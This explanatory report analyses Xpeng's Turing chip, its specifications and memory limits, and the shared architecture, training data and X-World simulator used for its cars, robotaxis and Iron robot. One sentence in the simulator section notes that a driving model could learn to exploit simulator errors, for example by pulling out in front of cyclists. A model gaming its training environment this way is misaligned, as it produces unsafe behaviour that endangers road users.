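# Xpeng's Turing AI chips as shared computing for its cars, robotaxis and Iron humanoid robot

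## Xpeng's plan to run cars, robotaxis and robots on one chip

Xpeng is a Chinese electric car maker based in Guangzhou. It builds most of its cars there and in Zhaoqing, in the same province, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, according to the company profile in its press releases. It also designs its own AI processor, called Turing. Before the chip went into production, which was planned for the second quarter of 2025, Xpeng announced in AAP's *XPENG Unveils AI Tech Tree Strategy Upgrade to Reshape Future Mobility* that it intended to use the chip in cars, flying cars and robots.

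The plan is largely that of He Xiaopeng, the company's chairman and chief executive. He once oversaw Amap, one of China's largest mobility platforms, and in June 2026 he took direct charge of Xpeng's robot business, according to headlines collected under *何小鹏* by the technology site DoNews. He presents the company's technology each year at AI Day. At the November 2025 event, XPENG (2025) showed a driving model, a robotaxi, a new version of its humanoid robot Iron and two flying systems as four applications of what it calls "physical AI". On 25 November 2026, in Guangzhou, He Xiaopeng put cars and robots under a single scheme, the Turing architecture, which divides a machine's work into planning, choosing actions and real-time control.

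*XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* (Monika, 2026) summarises the event's news for each machine. Older Xpeng cars with Nvidia chips will start receiving a reduced version of the company's current driving model in December 2026, and new buyers will be able to subscribe to driver assistance from the second quarter of 2027. Xpeng has begun carrying robotaxi passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, though an employee told the reporter 周 (2026), in *对话何小鹏*, a group interview for Jiemian News, that only invited staff could ride so far. The company plans a demonstration service in some areas by the end of 2026 and will launch a purpose-built robotaxi, the YOYO-01, in 2027. Iron gave a speech and took questions from journalists, and Xpeng says it was not remotely controlled (凤凰网, *何小鹏：小鹏IRON人形机器人不做表演，要做能上岗的工作伙伴*, 2026). Xpeng plans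 to start hardware production of Iron in January 2027 and to use the robot as a sales assistant in its own shops.

### The concepts behind the plan

Large numbers of processors in a data centre train the model for a car or robot by running it on recorded examples, measuring its errors and adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Training can take days or weeks. Engineers then copy the finished weights into the car or robot, where the Turing chip runs the model on live camera images. This step, called inference, has to finish within a fraction of a second, using only the electricity and cooling the machine can spare.

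Manufacturers rate such chips in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The first Volkswagen with Xpeng's technology carries two Turing chips with a joint rating of 1,500 TOPS, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026). If that car chose a movement ten times a second, it could use at most 150 trillion operations for each choice. In practice it would use fewer, because processors are often idle until data arrives from memory. The rating also depends on numerical precision. A chip can usually perform more operations per second when each number is stored in fewer bits, so comparing two ratings means little unless both use the same precision.

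The driving model on these chips is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Earlier VLA models described the scene in language before producing a movement, but Xpeng's second generation, VLA 2.0, skips that step. After the 2025 event, CEO He Xiaopeng said in KrASIA's *Xpeng’s next chapter lies in physical AI, says CEO He Xiaopeng* that the model still has an internal language, though not a human one, and that engineers can decode it to find out why a car chose not to turn left. Xpeng's "physical AI" is another name for embodied AI, the wider field of AI that senses and acts through a physical machine.

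Xpeng's driver assistance system, NGP, can drive on city streets and motorways, but a human has to watch it and step in when necessary. A Level 4 system needs no human driver as long as it stays within a defined area and set of conditions. A model that is good enough for NGP can be far from good enough for Level 4, because a mistake that a supervising driver would correct by braking may cause a collision in a car without a driver.

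### Six layers that machines can share

A company that says its car and robot share technology may mean any of six things. The bottom layer is the chip. Designing a chip is a large one-time expense, so every additional machine that uses it lowers the design cost per unit. The next layer is the inference software, which translates a trained model into instructions for a particular chip and makes it fit the available memory and response time. The third layer is the facilities for data and training, which include data-centre processors, storage, simulators, and tools for sorting recordings and grading a model's performance.

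Model weights are a separate layer, and sharing them would be the deepest form of sharing, because a robot would start with skills a model had learned on the road. Control and safety know-how covers turning an intended movement into commands for motors and brakes, and stopping the machine before it hits somebody. The last layer is the factory, with its suppliers, inspection methods and tests.

Products can share a model without sharing a chip. *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (Sia, 2026) describes software that Xpeng developed to run VLA 2.0 in real time on Nvidia's Orin-X, the processor in many of its older cars. Iron is closer to the opposite case, because it has three Turing chips but runs partly different models from the car.

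"Shared compute" can refer to the chip on board or to the data centre, and each offers a different kind of saving. If a car and a robot use the same type of chip, they share the cost of designing it, but each still needs its own chips, and a robot can't use those in an idle car. In a data centre, teams can share the processors themselves. The robot team can use processors that the driving team leaves free at night, but if both teams need them in the same week, one has to wait.

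By rough arithmetic, Iron could at first cover only a small part of the chip's design cost, leaving cars to pay for most of it. DoNews lists a July 2026 report that Xpeng planned capacity for more than 1,000 robots a month by the end of the year. At three chips each, they would need about 3,000 chips a month. Xpeng delivered 62,700 cars in the weak first quarter of 2026, or about 21,000 a month. If each car had carried one Turing chip, robots at that rate would have added about a seventh to the number of chips. Cars with several chips would make the robots' share smaller, and older cars with Nvidia chips would make it larger.

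### "One set of infrastructure, two kinds of product"

Xpeng describes its plan as "one set of infrastructure, two kinds of product". The fullest account is 东方财富网's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026), on the finance portal Eastmoney, which closely follows the company's wording. The two products are smart cars, including robotaxis, and humanoid robots. They share computing power, data infrastructure and Xpeng's experience in control and safety, and each then develops special abilities to suit its body and tasks. The Chinese word for computing power, *suanli*, covers both onboard chips and data centres, so it is unclear which Xpeng means. Iron has three Turing chips, so either reading is plausible.

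Model weights are missing from that list. 杨 (2026) reported a similar list in *小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构VLA 3.0*, made up of computing power, body control, data and safety systems. The models Xpeng runs on each machine help explain the omission. According to 周, the car uses VLA 2.0 and a multimodal model, which handles both language and images. The robot uses a multimodal model and two VLA models, one for navigation and one for manipulating objects. Models of the same type can have different weights, and the car has no counterpart to the robot's manipulation model.

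At the group interview, a journalist asked He Xiaopeng what cars, robotaxis and robots could really reuse, given that they work in different surroundings and learn from different data. He Xiaopeng gave navigation as an example. Xpeng developed it in cars first, and a robot also needs it to pass between people without touching them and to manage slopes and stairs. He said Xpeng had not demonstrated this that day and would do so in 2027. He also said that a robot needs better language understanding, task planning and whole-body control than a car, and that a car makes far heavier demands on its battery and a robot on its joints.

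This answer is more careful than the one he gave KrASIA a year earlier. He said then that the robot and Xpeng's cars shared perception, domain controllers (the computers that run a group of functions in a car) and "about 70% of the AI software", while the robot's joints and synthetic skin had no equivalent in cars. He also said that he had no exact figure for the overlap in components. It is unclear what the 70% measures, since counting lines of code, software modules or trained weights would each give a different result. A robot could also reuse most of the code and still have to learn nearly everything about its job from scratch.

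Xpeng's robot team takes its data-processing and evaluation tools from the car business, 东方财富网 reports. But Xpeng has had to gather much of the robots' data anew, because motorway video doesn't show, for example, how hard to grip a cup. It has built a data factory of about 50,000 square metres for its robots, where staff collect examples from more than 250 scenes and 15 types of job, according to 周. The材料 includes first-person recordings and sessions in which people steer real robots by remote control, as well as simulated and internet data.

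The transfer from cars to robots is easier to see in safety. Iron has a version of automatic emergency braking, which stops a car in front of a pedestrian, and 凤凰网 reports that it can stop the robot in as little as one second. Xpeng runs a separate automated assembly line for the robot but uses inspection and testing methods from its cars. It also expects to apply ideas from its work on the robot's touch and interaction to its cars.

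Xpeng's private cars have much more in common with its robotaxi than with its humanoid robot. He Xiaopeng told KrASIA that the car and the robotaxi share the same hardware and software. The company built its robotaxi on the GX, a large SUV that it also sells to families, and S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* describes it as using Turing chips and VLA 2.0. Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025) reports that He Xiaopeng also announced a "Robo" version of existing models at the 2025 event, with the robotaxi's hardware and four Turing chips, for private owners. Because the two vehicles are so similar, evidence that sharing works between them is only weak evidence that it works for a humanoid robot.

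### He's case for developing everything in-house

He holds that developing a single piece of hardware or software in isolation will be worth less and less in robotics. He thinks a company may instead need its own chip, models, control software and robot body, and the ability to combine fields and manufacture around the world. He reasons that a robot fails at its weakest part. A model may plan a movement perfectly and the robot may still drop the object because a joint responds late. A team that controls every layer can change the joint, the control software or the model, whichever is cheapest, and feed the results back into training.

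In the interview he also said that he used to think in terms of raising a capability by 30%, but later found that making the same capability 20% or 30% cheaper could be worth more. He thinks people from the internet and AI industries tend to miss this. He expects other companies' general-purpose models to keep improving at reasoning and planning, and welcomes it. But he thinks action, real-time control and hardware would still need separate solutions, and that some of the data for them, such as touch and temperature, comes only from physical machines. He also argues that a company that masters all of this in a humanoid could add a few parts and build a different kind of car, so successful robot companies may one day upend carmakers.

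Moving Xpeng's driving model from Turing to Nvidia's Orin-X took new training and low-level engineering, because the two chips differ in design, computing power, memory and response time. A company avoids this kind of work when it designs the chip and the model together. Yet Xpeng is about to ship the result to customers, so owning the chip is a convenience, perhaps a large one, but not a strict requirement. Volkswagen buys Xpeng's chips and driving model for cars that it builds itself, so there is still a market for individual layers, at least in cars. He Xiaopeng also has an obvious interest in the argument, because he heads a company that has already spent the money. His rival Li Bin, the chairman of the carmaker NIO, argued at an event on the same day for putting AI into a carmaker's own operations (徐, 2026, *李斌、何小鹏羊城隔空“对话*).

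### What savings would look like

The case for one chip and one infrastructure depends on whether sharing them saves Xpeng money, time or data at each step from the chip to the factory. All three savings would leave evidence, but that evidence is easy to misread.

Sharing a chip with the cars has not made Xpeng's humanoid robot cheap to develop. Xpeng spent nearly 3 billion yuan on humanoid research and development in 2026, which 周 considers possibly the most in the industry. That is about as much as the whole company's research and development expense for the third quarter, which Gasgoo puts at 2.85 billion yuan. Sharing may still have lowered the cost, which would show if the robot did more than those of competitors that spent the same amount.

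Xpeng's record on development time is mixed so far. The company says its robotaxi went from road tests with a person in the driver's seat to tests without one in eight months. That is quick, and having a supervised driving system already on sale must have helped, but measuring how much would require a comparison with companies that started without one. Iron has taken longer than promised. A journalist at the group interview reminded He that he had committed to launching the robot by the end of 2026, but hardware production is now scheduled to start in January 2027.

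Savings in data would be the most informative, but they are the hardest to see from outside. If driving experience helps a robot, a navigation model that starts from the car's weights should reach a given standard with fewer hours of robot recordings than one trained from scratch. Engineers can run that comparison in a few weeks. At AI Day, Xpeng instead announced a 10- to 12-fold increase in the speed of training its latest driving model. That figure measures how fast the company improves one machine's model, not how much of it a second machine can use.

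## Designing one chip for three kinds of machine

Xpeng began work on the Turing chip in 2020 and took about five years to get it into a car that customers could buy. It kept buying Nvidia processors in the meantime. Its G9, a large SUV, used two Orin chips rated at a combined 508 TOPS, according to NVIDIA's *An Elevated Experience*. KrASIA's *Is Xpeng’s G7 the new benchmark for assisted driving thanks to Turing silicon?* reports that the chip team scrapped earlier versions and settled the core design only in 2022. Xpeng wanted the chip to have spare computing power for five years, so the designers had to guess what driving models would need eight years ahead. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, was the hardest need to predict.

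Xpeng completed the tape-out of Turing on 23 August 2024, handing over the finished layout so the first samples could be made. Four days later it presented Turing as the world's first chip for robots, cars and flying vehicles, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG completes tape-out of self-developed TURING chip* (2024). The first car with the chip was the G7, an SUV unveiled in June 2025. Only the most expensive version, the Ultra, had Turing chips, while the cheaper Max kept two Orin-X chips.

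He Xiaopeng said on an earnings call that Xpeng had shipped more than 200,000 Turing chips by March 2026 and hoped to ship nearly a million over the year (Internet Info Agency, 2026). At three chips per car, 200,000 would be enough for only about 67,000 cars. In April the company put Turing into the mid-range and top versions of its bestseller, the Mona M03, completing its move away from Nvidia across its core range, according to Caixin's *XPeng Completes Shift From Nvidia to In-House AI Chips Across Lineup* (2026). Xpeng's president, Brian Gu, has since told CNBC that every car the company now sells uses Turing, as 凤凰网 reported on 1 December.

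### The parts of the chip

Two neural processing units, which Xpeng designed itself, do most of the chip's arithmetic. A neural processing unit is built almost entirely to multiply and add large grids of numbers, so it can do this faster and with less energy than a general processor. Yole Group's *Xpeng Turing Central ADAS SoC*, a teardown of a chip from a G7, also lists a CPU for ordinary program code and a GPU for graphics and other parallel work.

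Xpeng advertises "40 cores" without saying what kind. Nvidia's Thor, the successor to Orin, has 14 CPU cores. Forty CPU cores would be a lot for a car chip, so Xpeng may be counting other kinds of core too. The total is a poor measure of speed in either case.

Two image signal processors clean up raw camera data, for example by reducing noise and balancing bright and dark areas. One prepares images for the AI and the other is for image synthesis, according to ChinaEVHome's *The Computing Power Race of NIO, XPeng, and Li Auto* (2025). Xpeng expects them to help at night, in rain and when a camera faces bright light. Tesla's software now takes raw camera data instead. Elon Musk has argued since 2022 that image signal processing adds delay and discards light the cameras captured. If he is right, a good model could work without these processors, which take up part of an expensive chip.

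The chip also has a safety island, a separate section that monitors the rest of the chip in real time. Xpeng included it to meet Level 4 safety requirements. It can detect when the main processors fail, but it can't take over their work, so a robotaxi still needs a second computer.

Reports differ slightly on how much memory the chips have. ChinaEVHome gives 64 GB for each chip, which would make 192 GB in a G7 Ultra, while globalchinaev's *XPeng's self-developed Turing AI Chip is 3 times greater than NVIDIA's* (2025) gives 216 GB for the three-chip system. The extra 24 GB may belong to another processor in the car.

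### Four missing specifications

Xpeng's announcements do not specify the numerical precision for the 750 TOPS figure, the manufacturing process, the memory bandwidth or the power draw. Outside analysts have supplied some of these details.

A chip's rating depends on the precision of the numbers it processes and on whether the rating assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The skipped operations still count toward the rating. Nvidia rates one version of Thor at 2,070 trillion operations per second (TOPS) with 4-bit numbers and 1,035 TOPS with 8-bit numbers, both with sparsity. Without sparsity, the ratings fall to 1,035 TOPS and about 517 TOPS. ChinaEVHome describes Turing's 750 TOPS as a sparse figure. If Xpeng counts operations as Nvidia does, Turing's rating without sparsity is about 375 TOPS.

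Yole Group says the Turing chip is made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. This is probably right, because the full study includes photographs of the chip's layers, though Yole's product page also mentions a Xiaomi part, apparently left over from another report. Rival carmaker NIO uses a newer 5-nanometre process for the driving chip it designs, according to globalchinaev. A newer process usually allows more computing for the same electricity.

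ChinaEVHome estimates the bandwidth at 273 GB/s, assuming a rumoured 256-bit connection to a common type of memory. The figure comes from multiplying the 32 bytes such a connection carries per transfer by the memory's roughly 8.5 billion transfers a second. The estimate is plausible, because Nvidia gives the same figure for Thor with a connection of the same width. Power draw is the most important of the four specifications for a robot running on a small battery, but there is no comparable estimate for it. Yole Group's page mentions better performance per watt but gives no number.

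### Chips per machine

Xpeng gives a machine more computing power by adding chips. Buyers of the 2026 G6 and G9 can pay 12,000 yuan for the Ultra SE system with two chips or 20,000 yuan for the Ultra with three, according to EVMagz. In late 2025, EVMagz reported that some Max cars still had two Orin-X chips and the rest had one Turing. ArenaEV's *XPeng brings high-tech brains to budget EVs with new 2026 Mona M03* lists the M03 at 750 TOPS, and DoNews lists the Mona L03, a small SUV, at 1,500. The GX figure comes from a self-published car writer, 驾享手记 (2026), in *小鹏GX 2026款智能旗舰值得买吗？*, and is less certain than the others. The robotaxi and Iron figures come from Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025).

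| Machine | Turing chips | Joint rating (TOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Max cars | 1 | 750 |
| Mona M03 (2026) | 1, judging by the rating | 750 |
| Mona L03 | 2, judging by the rating | 1,500 |
| G6 and G9 Ultra SE | 2 | 1,500 |
| G6, G7 and G9 Ultra | 3 | 2,250 |
| GX | 4, judging by the rating | 3,000 |
| Robo versions of private cars | 4 | 3,000 |
| Robotaxi | 4 | 3,000 |
| Iron | 3 | 2,250 |

The joint ratings of 2,250 TOPS for three chips and 3,000 TOPS for four both work out to 750 TOPS per chip, so they are simple sums. A single model can rarely use the full total, because each chip reads its own memory quickly but exchanges data with the other chips over much slower links. NIO's older cars had four Orin-X chips with a joint rating of 1,016 TOPS, but according to ChinaEVHome, the slow links kept the chips from sharing tasks or memory. NIO used two for driving and gave the others separate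 jobs.

Xpeng also divides up the G7 Ultra's three chips. Two run the driving model and the third runs a vision-language model for the cabin, so driving gets at most 1,500 of the 2,250 TOPS. 凤凰网 reported that on 27 August 2026 Xpeng announced it had switched on the "third chip" for a new assistant that can, for example, park the car on a spoken request. If this is the cabin chip, as it appears to be, the first Ultra owners had the hardware for about a year before they could use it this way.

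Iron's computing rating has gone down. In April 2025, AAP reported Xpeng's figure of 3,000 TOPS for an earlier version, which would have needed four chips at 750 TOPS each. The version Xpeng showed that November had three chips.

### Why 750 TOPS can produce nine words a second

Xpeng says one Turing chip can run a model with 30 billion parameters, or weights. Such a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token, the chip has to do one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 60 billion operations per token. At 750 trillion operations per second, the chip could generate 12,500 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit.

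But the chip also has to read the weights. At 8 bits each they fill 30 GB, far more than a processor can hold in its internal memory, so it must fetch all 30 GB again for every token. At an assumed bandwidth of 270 GB/s, it can do this nine times a second, producing nine tokens. That takes about 0.54 trillion operations, less than a thousandth of what the chip could do in a second, so doubling its TOPS would not make it faster. Storing the weights in 4 bits would double the speed to 18 tokens a second, and a model that used only some of its weights for each token would be faster still.

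A result from Xpeng fits this estimate. Liu Xianming, who heads the company's general intelligence centre, said in August 2026 that a single Turing chip had run a complete general-purpose language model at more than 20 tokens a second, according to 东方财富网. He did not give the model's size in that report. At 270 GB/s, a chip producing 20 tokens a second can read 13.5 GB per token, enough for a dense model of 13.5 billion weights at 8 bits or 27 billion at 4 bits. That is fast enough for conversation, since people speak at perhaps three or four tokens a second. But if the model wrote out 500 tokens of reasoning before answering, the customer would wait 25 seconds.

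Driving makes better use of the chip's arithmetic capacity because the camera images become many tokens at once, and the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all of them. For 1,000 image tokens, the same 30-billion-parameter model would need 80 milliseconds for arithmetic at full speed and 111 milliseconds to read the weights, so the two times are nearly balanced.

Both times are still too long for assisted driving, for which ChinaEVHome puts the limit at 20 to 30 milliseconds. In 30 milliseconds, Turing could read about 8 GB, or 8 billion weights at 8 bits. Orin-X could read about 6 GB, and carmakers that used it kept their models to 4 billion weights or fewer. The 30-billion figure therefore describes a model that fits in the chip's memory and could talk to passengers or plan a robot's errands. One chip could not run it quickly enough to steer, even at 4 bits.

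This also makes it hard to accept Xpeng's claim that customisation allows 100% use of the chip's computing power. A chip might come close during long stretches of image processing, but it can't while generating text for one person. The claim means little unless Xpeng says which model it ran and how it measured utilisation.

### One Turing against three Orin-X

In November 2024, Xpeng said that one Turing chip equalled three Orin-X chips or two of Tesla's self-driving chips, according to *Xpeng details new AI Turing chip for its future cars* (2024). The Orin-X comparison holds for peak arithmetic speed, since Xpeng's figure of 750 TOPS for Turing is 2.95 times NVIDIA's 8-bit rating of 254 TOPS for Orin. ChinaEVHome counts only about 200 of Orin-X's TOPS as useful for large models, which would make the ratio 3.75. Both ratios assume that Xpeng's figure is also for 8-bit numbers.

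The claim doesn't hold for memory bandwidth. Orin-X can read 205 GB/s and Turing an estimated 273 GB/s, only about a third more. Three Orin-X chips could together read 615 GB/s, more than twice as much as one Turing, although the slow links between them would make it hard to use all of that for one model. A Turing chip should therefore come close to its advertised advantage when it processes many image tokens at once, but lose most of it when it generates text.

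At least one article has also overstated the comparison. Xpeng said that the G7's three chips were roughly equal to nine Orin-X chips, which is close to the ratio of their ratings. But in the introduction to its article on the G7, KrASIA put them at nearly nine times a standard pair of Orin-X chips. A pair is rated at 508 TOPS, so the ratio is only 4.4.

He Xiaopeng says that tuning the chip, the models and the compiler (the program that translates a model into chip instructions) for one another has raised "effective" computing power about tenfold, according to GMT8Press. That is possible, especially if the earlier software left the chip mostly idle. However, the figure has no stated baseline, and some of the gain may come from changing the model to need less computation, which can also help on an Nvidia chip.

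Since September 2026, Xpeng has offered VLA 2.0 Lite, a reduced driving model, to Max cars with a single Turing chip, the technology site TechWeb reports. Cars with two Orin-X chips are due to receive it from December. The Turing car has more peak computing power (750 TOPS against 508) but less total memory bandwidth (about 273 GB/s against 410). Xpeng adapts the model to each platform, so the two versions will not be identical, but if it published their sizes and their response times in the same driving test, a buyer would learn more than from another ratio of TOPS.

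### What cars, robotaxis and robots need

The clearest difference between the robot and the other two machines is how quickly the chips would drain the battery. Nvidia's Thor module for robots uses between 40 and 130 watts, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. If Turing is similar, three chips draw between 120 and 390 watts. That would use at most half a percent of an 80 kWh car battery per hour. Xpeng did not give Iron's battery capacity when it showed the robot in November 2025, but in a humanoid with a 2 kWh battery, the chips alone would use between 6% and 20% of the charge every hour.

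All that electricity turns into heat. A car has room for liquid cooling, though a robotaxi may have to keep its computer cool through a whole day of summer traffic. Iron has to shed heat from inside a body covered in soft synthetic skin, close to people who may touch it. Iron also has less space. The developer kit for the car version of Thor is 37 centimetres long, weighs about 6 kilograms and has a system power of 350 watts, according to NVIDIA. A box that size would fit easily in a car but take up much of a robot's chest, though a production computer can be smaller.

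Cars need to make decisions quickly because they move fast. He Xiaopeng told reporters at the G7 launch that weaker chips process three to ten images a second and stronger ones up to 30. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 2.8 metres between images at ten a second and less than a metre at 30. A robot walks slowly, but it has to correct its balance hundreds of times a second. Each correction takes little computation but has to arrive on time, so generating a long answer to a customer must never delay a command to the robot's ankle. Iron's three chips run both the large models and the whole-body control, with little help from the cloud. Xpeng can separate these jobs by running them on different chips or on different sections of one chip.

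If the computer fails in a private car, the driver can take over, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so. Electrek reports that Xpeng's robotaxi has duplicate hardware, so some of its 3,000 TOPS must be for backup. A robot in a shop can usually stop safely, but one with two legs may fall over unless it keeps enough working control to stand still or crouch.

A single chip design has to compromise between these needs. DIGITIMES's *XPeng's Turing chip expands beyond cars* (2026) describes Turing as originally designed for driving, despite what Xpeng said about robots at its launch, and the chip's known features support that. Its two image processors and a safety island built for Level 4 suit a car with many cameras. A chip designed only for a talking robot would probably give up some peak arithmetic for more bandwidth and lower power. One for a cheap car with basic assistance could be much smaller.

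Xpeng reduces the compromise of using one chip design in all three machines by varying the number of chips in each. But every additional chip needs its own memory, power supply and cooling, and a model that runs on two chips may need two copies of its weights. He Xiaopeng has said that better compilers may eventually let one chip do the work of three. Using fewer chips would save Xpeng money in cars, but it would help Iron more because the robot could also run longer and have more room inside.

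### Buying a general chip instead

Nvidia sells Thor for both cars and robots, so a company can run both on closely related chips without designing its own. Both versions have 14 CPU cores and the same bandwidth, but the robot module has more memory and an adjustable power limit. Nvidia's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* lists the car version's specifications, and Electronic Design's *Jetson Thor Delivers Edge AI Performance to Physical Systems* describes the robot version.

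| | Turing | Thor for cars | Thor for robots (T5000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rating, trillions of operations per second | 750, precision not published | 1,000 at 8 bits, 2,000 at 4 bits | 1,035 at 8 bits, 2,070 at 4 bits (both sparse) |
| Memory bandwidth | about 273 GB/s, outside estimate | 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Memory per chip | 64 GB, reported | 64 GB | up to 128 GB |
| Power | not published | 350 W for the whole developer kit | 40–130 W |

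If Turing's rating is for 8-bit numbers, the full version of Thor has about a third more peak computing power than Turing. The Thor-U version in Chinese cars has about 700 TOPS, slightly less than Turing. When globalchinaev notes that three Turing chips exceed Thor's 2,000 TOPS, it is comparing three chips with one and using Thor's 4-bit rating. Neither company's chip has an advantage in memory bandwidth, and the AI chief of Zhuoyu, a Chinese supplier of driving systems, told ChinaEVHome that Thor-U is as limited by memory as Orin-X. NIO's own chip has more bandwidth, at 546 GB/s, which would double the nine tokens a second in the example above.

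A general chip has other advantages. Its maker bears the risk of a failed design and spreads the cost over many customers, and a buyer can switch to a better chip when one appears. Xpeng is tied to decisions it made in 2022, before anyone knew what driving models would look like in 2026. Thor also supports 4-bit numbers, which halve the data to read compared with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia documents Thor's suitability for systems that must meet ASIL-D, the strictest level in the main safety standard for car electronics. An AI-generated digest on Caixin's page says that Nvidia's chips cost less in the early stages than developing one's own, but that carmakers leave some of the chips' capacity unused.

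Gu argues that designing Turing lets Xpeng fit chip, models and software closely together, control its supply and hold down costs. He also says Turing is several times as powerful as the Orin-X chips it replaced, but by 2025 Xpeng could have replaced them with Nvidia's Thor instead. KrASIA's *Xpeng’s Turing AI chip nears mass production, takes aim at Nvidia* reported that Nvidia had delivered Thor late, and carmakers that depend on a supplier have to wait for it. Even so, Li Auto began delivering cars with Thor-U in May 2025, a month before Xpeng unveiled the G7. Designing its own chip did not get Xpeng comparable computing power any sooner, so the benefit has to come from price, supply or how well the models run on it.

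## Training the shared model and fitting it onto the chip

The Turing architecture splits the work of a car or robot among three systems that run at different speeds. System 2 interprets a goal and plans the task. System 1 chooses an action based on the plan, camera images and the state of the machine's body. System 0 converts the action into commands for motors, brakes and steering. 东方财富网 reports that goals and actions pass down the systems, while the body's state and the results of each action pass back up.

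In a car, VLA 2.0 serves as System 1. Xpeng had the model on the road before it announced the architecture, which is still partly a plan because the company is still connecting the model to memory and task planning above it and to the car's motion controls below it.

### One right turn

Suppose a car's route turns right at a crossing where a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb. System 2 keeps track of the route, which changes only occasionally. System 1 uses images from seven cameras to draw a path for the next six seconds, in which the car slows, waits for the pedestrian and then turns. *TuringPAI* (Wu, Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLA 2.0 Lite, the reduced version of the model, draws this path as 72 points and produces a new one 12 times a second. At 30 kilometres an hour, the car moves about 70 centimetres between paths.

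System 0 works out how much braking and steering will keep the car on the first part of the path. Xpeng's latest controller for this, X-VMC 2.0, coordinates the motor, brakes, steering and suspension. If the road is wet and the car slows less than planned, System 1 draws the next path from the car's actual speed. If roadworks block the turning, System 2 has to find another route. This division lets a large, slow model plan without delaying the braking.

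### Acting without writing out the reasons

VLA 2.0 turns each image into visual tokens, lists of numbers that each describe a small patch of the image. It then relates the tokens to one another, to the route and to the car's speed, and uses the result to produce a path. The intermediate results are implicit tokens, which carry information from vision to action but don't correspond to words.

Writing out reasons in words, one token at a time, would take too long. *XCoT-VLA* (Wu et al., 2026) quantifies this delay for Xpeng. Each extra token took 3.25 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. An 80-token explanation would take an estimated 279 milliseconds or more, but a car that plans 12 times a second has only 83 milliseconds for each plan. The paper instead uses a fixed vocabulary of commands. Three of these, "prepare right turn", "decelerate" and "yield to hazard", would describe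 the turn above. A decision needs two to six such tokens and takes at most 39 to 66 milliseconds, depending on input length.

These times may not apply in a car. Depending on the version, an H100 reads its memory about 7 to 12 times as fast as Turing is thought to. If memory speed is the limit, six tokens alone would take 140 to 240 milliseconds on Turing.

The commands helped most with lane changes. A model that gave no reasons had an average sideways error of 1.62 metres after six seconds. Written reasons reduced this to 0.77 metres, and the short commands reduced it to 0.65. Most of the gain therefore came from giving a reason in any form, and the short commands mainly made this practical. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because a second test in *XCoT-VLA* starts from exactly the same errors but ends at 1.11 metres. Wu and colleagues describe the two test sets as different,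 so the identical starting figures are hard to explain.

The paper presents the commands as research and does not say that customers' cars use them. The commands would be consistent with He Xiaopeng's remark to KrASIA that engineers can decode the model's internal language.

### The recordings and the processors

Xpeng trains its driving models mainly on recordings of its own cars. *X-Foresight* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 280,000 hours of them, cut into 34 million clips of up to 30 seconds. City driving makes up 87% of the clips. About a fifth show a car keeping to its lane on an open road, another fifth show lane changes, and 6% show encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For VLA 2.0 Lite, Xpeng used 298,000 hours.

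The 280,000 hours of driving come to 13.8 trillion tokens, or nearly 14,000 per second. That is a lot for a chip in a car to process, and Xpeng's engineers have put much of their effort into using fewer tokens.

Xpeng trains the model on Nvidia hardware. *TuringViT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the visual encoder, the part of the model that turns images into tokens, took about 53,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 chips. On 1,024 chips, the number used in the largest X-Foresight runs, this would take just over two days.

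### Learning from simulated roads

Driving recordings contain few emergencies. In those used to build Xpeng's simulator, X-World, the car was driving normally 74.8% of the time and standing still 21%, which leaves about 4% for everything else, such as hard acceleration. Road tests add little, because testers can't safely create a near-collision or repeat one exactly.

*X-World* (Zheng, Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates video for all seven cameras. Engineers give it a short clip of real video and a sequence of movements, and it generates what the cameras would have shown. They can also place other vehicles and lane markings, or change the weather with a written instruction. The driving model reacts to the generated video, X-World generates video of the result, and the cycle repeats.

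The team started from WAN 2.2, an open video model from Alibaba with 5 billion parameters. Their first version refined each clip in about 50 steps and produced it all at once, so a driving model could not react partway through. They then trained a second version that takes four steps and generates one short chunk at a time. This version is trained on its own earlier output, including its mistakes, which helps keep small errors from growing as the video gets longer. The published examples run for up to 24 seconds.

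In one example, engineers added a cyclist who darts out from behind a black car, and the driving model stopped in time. In another, the human driver had waited behind a car that turned out to be parked, and the model drove around it. Xpeng uses X-World both to test VLA 2.0 and to train it by trial and error. *X-World* gives sample videos but no scores as evidence of the simulator's realism, so it is hard to tell how often the simulator is wrong. The driving model would learn to exploit such mistakes during training, for instance by pulling out in front of cyclists if simulated ones always braked for cars.

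X-Foresight builds prediction into the driving model itself. During training, the model has to predict what each camera will show next as well as the path the driver took. To predict that a gap will close, it has to learn how other cars move. Training minimises

total error = path error + α × camera error + β × map error,

where the map shows the surroundings from above, and α and β set how much the camera and map predictions count.

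Consecutive video frames look almost the same, so a model can predict the next one fairly well by copying the last. Ding, Zheng and colleagues therefore had the model predict one second of video at a time, and gradually increased the spacing between these segments from one second to three. They also chose moments near hard braking, acceleration or steering more often than quiet ones.

In Xpeng's own tests, these changes lowered the share of frames with a predicted collision from 0.228% to 0.191%, or 37 fewer frames in 100,000, with both models trained on 1,024 processors. The collisions were predicted from planned paths and were not crashes on the road. A model trained with the same methods on 128 processors reached 0.216%, better than the standard model on 1,024, although it had an extra round of training. How Xpeng presents its recordings to the model seems to matter at least as much as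 how many processors it has. The improvement should also require little extra computing from the car's chip, because the tests used a single pass through the model and generated no video.

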